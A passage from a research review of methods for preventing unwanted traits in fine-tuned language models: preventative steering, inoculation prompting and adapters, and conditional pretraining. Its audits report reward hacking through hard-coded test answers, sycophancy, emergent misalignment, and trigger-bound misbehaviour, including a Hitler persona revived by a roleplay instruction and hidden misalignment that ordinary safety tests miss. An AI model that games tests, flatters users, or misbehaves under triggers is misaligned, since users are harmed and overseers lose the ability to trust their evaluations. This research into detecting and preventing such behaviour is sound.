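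*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) compares the methods directly in nine experiments, each with one trait to learn and one to avoid. On average, preventative steering gave a better trade-off than concept ablation, but the uncertainty was large, and the researchers found the directions to ablate in a different way from the original method.

### An audit of preventative steering

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination or sycophancy, while adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. They then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. These are the results for hallucination:

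| Model | Harmful compliance, strength 0 | Harmful compliance, strength 3 | Hallucination, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Harmful compliance fell by 39 to 85 points, far more than hallucination did. Most of this drop had happened by a strength of 1.25, when hallucination was still above 96% in every model. MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points as the strength changed, and coherence stayed flat or rose slightly, so neither measure revealed the shift.

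The shift made the models safer, but it may only be a return to earlier behavior. Before any steering, the models trained on hallucination data complied with far more harmful requests than those trained on sycophancy data (61% against 8% for Llama). The hallucination data had apparently made the models less likely to refuse, and Tang and colleagues suggest that much of the vector's effect was to counteract this. The recovery was also incomplete. On unsafe prompts from XSTest, compliance leveled off at roughly 25–30% in the smaller Qwen model and 37–43% in the larger one.

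Steering against sycophancy reduced the targeted behavior more, to between 28% and 76%, but had mixed effects on safety. In Llama, compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench and fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on XSTest. In the larger Qwen model, HarmBench compliance was 48% both before and after, while XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%. A developer who ran only one of these benchmarks could have drawn the wrong conclusion about either model.

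Ordinary steering looks much stronger in the same audit, but the results can't be used to rank the two methods because they started from very different trait rates. Tang and colleagues applied ordinary steering to the original models, which showed the traits only 4–34% of the time, whereas fine-tuning on the trait data had raised those rates to 89–100%. Subtracting the vector while the model ran pushed both traits below 6% in every model. Coherence stayed above 89% except in Llama with the hallucination vector, where it fell to 40%. The audit also didn't measure refusals under ordinary steering, and each result comes from a single training run.

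The weak effect on hallucination seems to conflict with the fact-learning experiment, where preventative steering brought hallucination fully back to normal. The audit used data chosen to elicit hallucination and steered only one layer, while Chen and Arditi used true facts and steered every layer. Either difference could have affected the results.

### Inoculation prompting

A developer can also add an instruction to the training examples that requests the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Two groups introduced this method, called inoculation prompting, in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math questions whose answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. With the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in the training data, the finished model answered new questions in English but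 still often in capitals. With an instruction to capitalize instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

They suggest this happens because the instruction makes the trait less surprising. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 after an English question, the push to learn it is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.95, the push is only 0.05. The capitals are still unexpected, so the model learns them as before.

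Further tests support this account. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code. For insecure code, an instruction that described subtle errors in the model's code also worked, but a similarly worded one that mentioned no errors did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The effect was weaker in a matching test with Alice, who wrote in capitals.

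In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to cheating, sycophancy, toxicity and misleading patterns in data. They trained a small Qwen model entirely on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training.

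One sycophancy experiment trained a model on math problems where the user's proposed solution was always right, so the model could learn to agree every time. Training with the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced later agreement with wrong solutions, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced later praise but mostly didn't reduce agreement with wrong solutions, which fits the evidence that flattery and factual deference are partly separate. The experiment didn't measure whether the model still accepted correct solutions, so the instructions may have made it reject some of those too.

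The instructions that worked best were generally those that most strongly brought out the bad behavior before training, so developers can choose one by testing candidates beforehand. The method is unreliable when no instruction brings out the behavior, for example because the model refuses. It can also make a model more likely to misbehave when a prompt asks it to, as happened with two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested.

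Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment, the spread of cheating into broader misbehavior, by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning. The models still learned to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) likewise found that models trained to cheat with inoculation instructions were about as well behaved as models that had never learned to cheat. In the same paper, training on synthetic documents instilled the belief that cheating is acceptable but did not prevent the misalignment.

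### Misbehavior tied to a trigger

An inoculated model may still have learned the bad behavior, but only for prompts that resemble the inoculation instruction. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that makes a model adopt Hitler's persona when a prompt asks for a certain answer format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when given that format. When they inoculated it with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the rate fell to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. When they used the same instruction at test time, the rate was nearly 100%. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back.

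In a separate experiment with insecure code, prompts as harmless as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" caused misalignment in inoculated models but not in the original model. Training GPT-4.1 on answers it had written itself reduced the problem. When given the exact training instruction, it still gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers.

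Diluting bad data can also leave misbehavior that appears mainly when a prompt resembles that data, so relying on an imperfect filter is risky. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. The model's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% on ordinary questions but reached 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in a code-like format. Most standard safety tests would miss this misalignment.

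Newer versions of inoculation try to narrow the range of prompts that trigger the unwanted trait. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that a selective version leaked less of the trait than the ordinary one in all 36 comparisons, although three differences were too small to be conclusive. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented token in place of a normal instruction, but mentioning "quarantine" in the prompt still raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51 on one set of tests.

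Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they first train to produce the bad trait. They keep this adapter attached and frozen while they train a second one on the task, then discard the first. In effect, this adds a task vector before training instead of subtracting one afterward. Because no prompt can reattach the discarded weights, triggers should be less likely to bring the trait back, and no new triggers appeared in three experiments with the basic version. The method also worked on traits that instructions couldn't bring out, but the model learned less of the desired trait than it did with inoculation prompting.

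### The 2023 pretraining comparison

The idea of labeling bad text so that a model can learn from it without imitating it is older than inoculation prompting. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested it in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They trained models with 124 million weights on 3.3 billion tokens and tried to prevent toxic text, leaks of personal information and badly formatted code. Three of their methods were:

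- Filtering, which discards the documents with the worst scores
- Unlikelihood training, which applies the unlikelihood loss to bad passages and ordinary training to the rest
- Conditional training, which puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line and always starts with the "good" marker when the model is in use

Conditional training gave the best overall trade-off. It cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and roughly matched ordinary training on language benchmarks, though not on a coding test. Filtering was also effective at reducing unwanted text, but it harmed general ability the most on two of the three tasks. Unlikelihood training made the model the most resistant to prompts designed to provoke toxic text, but the model had very low accuracy on a test of predicting a passage's last word. The method also did little to reduce personal information or improve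 code formatting.

Korbak and colleagues also compared prevention with later correction. Conditional training from the start gave a score of 0.0013 for leaks of personal information, compared with 0.0018 when it started halfway through and 0.0023 when it was used only for the last tenth. An automated attacker needed ten rounds to get as much personal information out of the model trained this way from the start as it got in one round from a model corrected later. The models corrected later also saw fewer labeled examples, so part of the advantage of starting early may come from the larger amount of labeled training.
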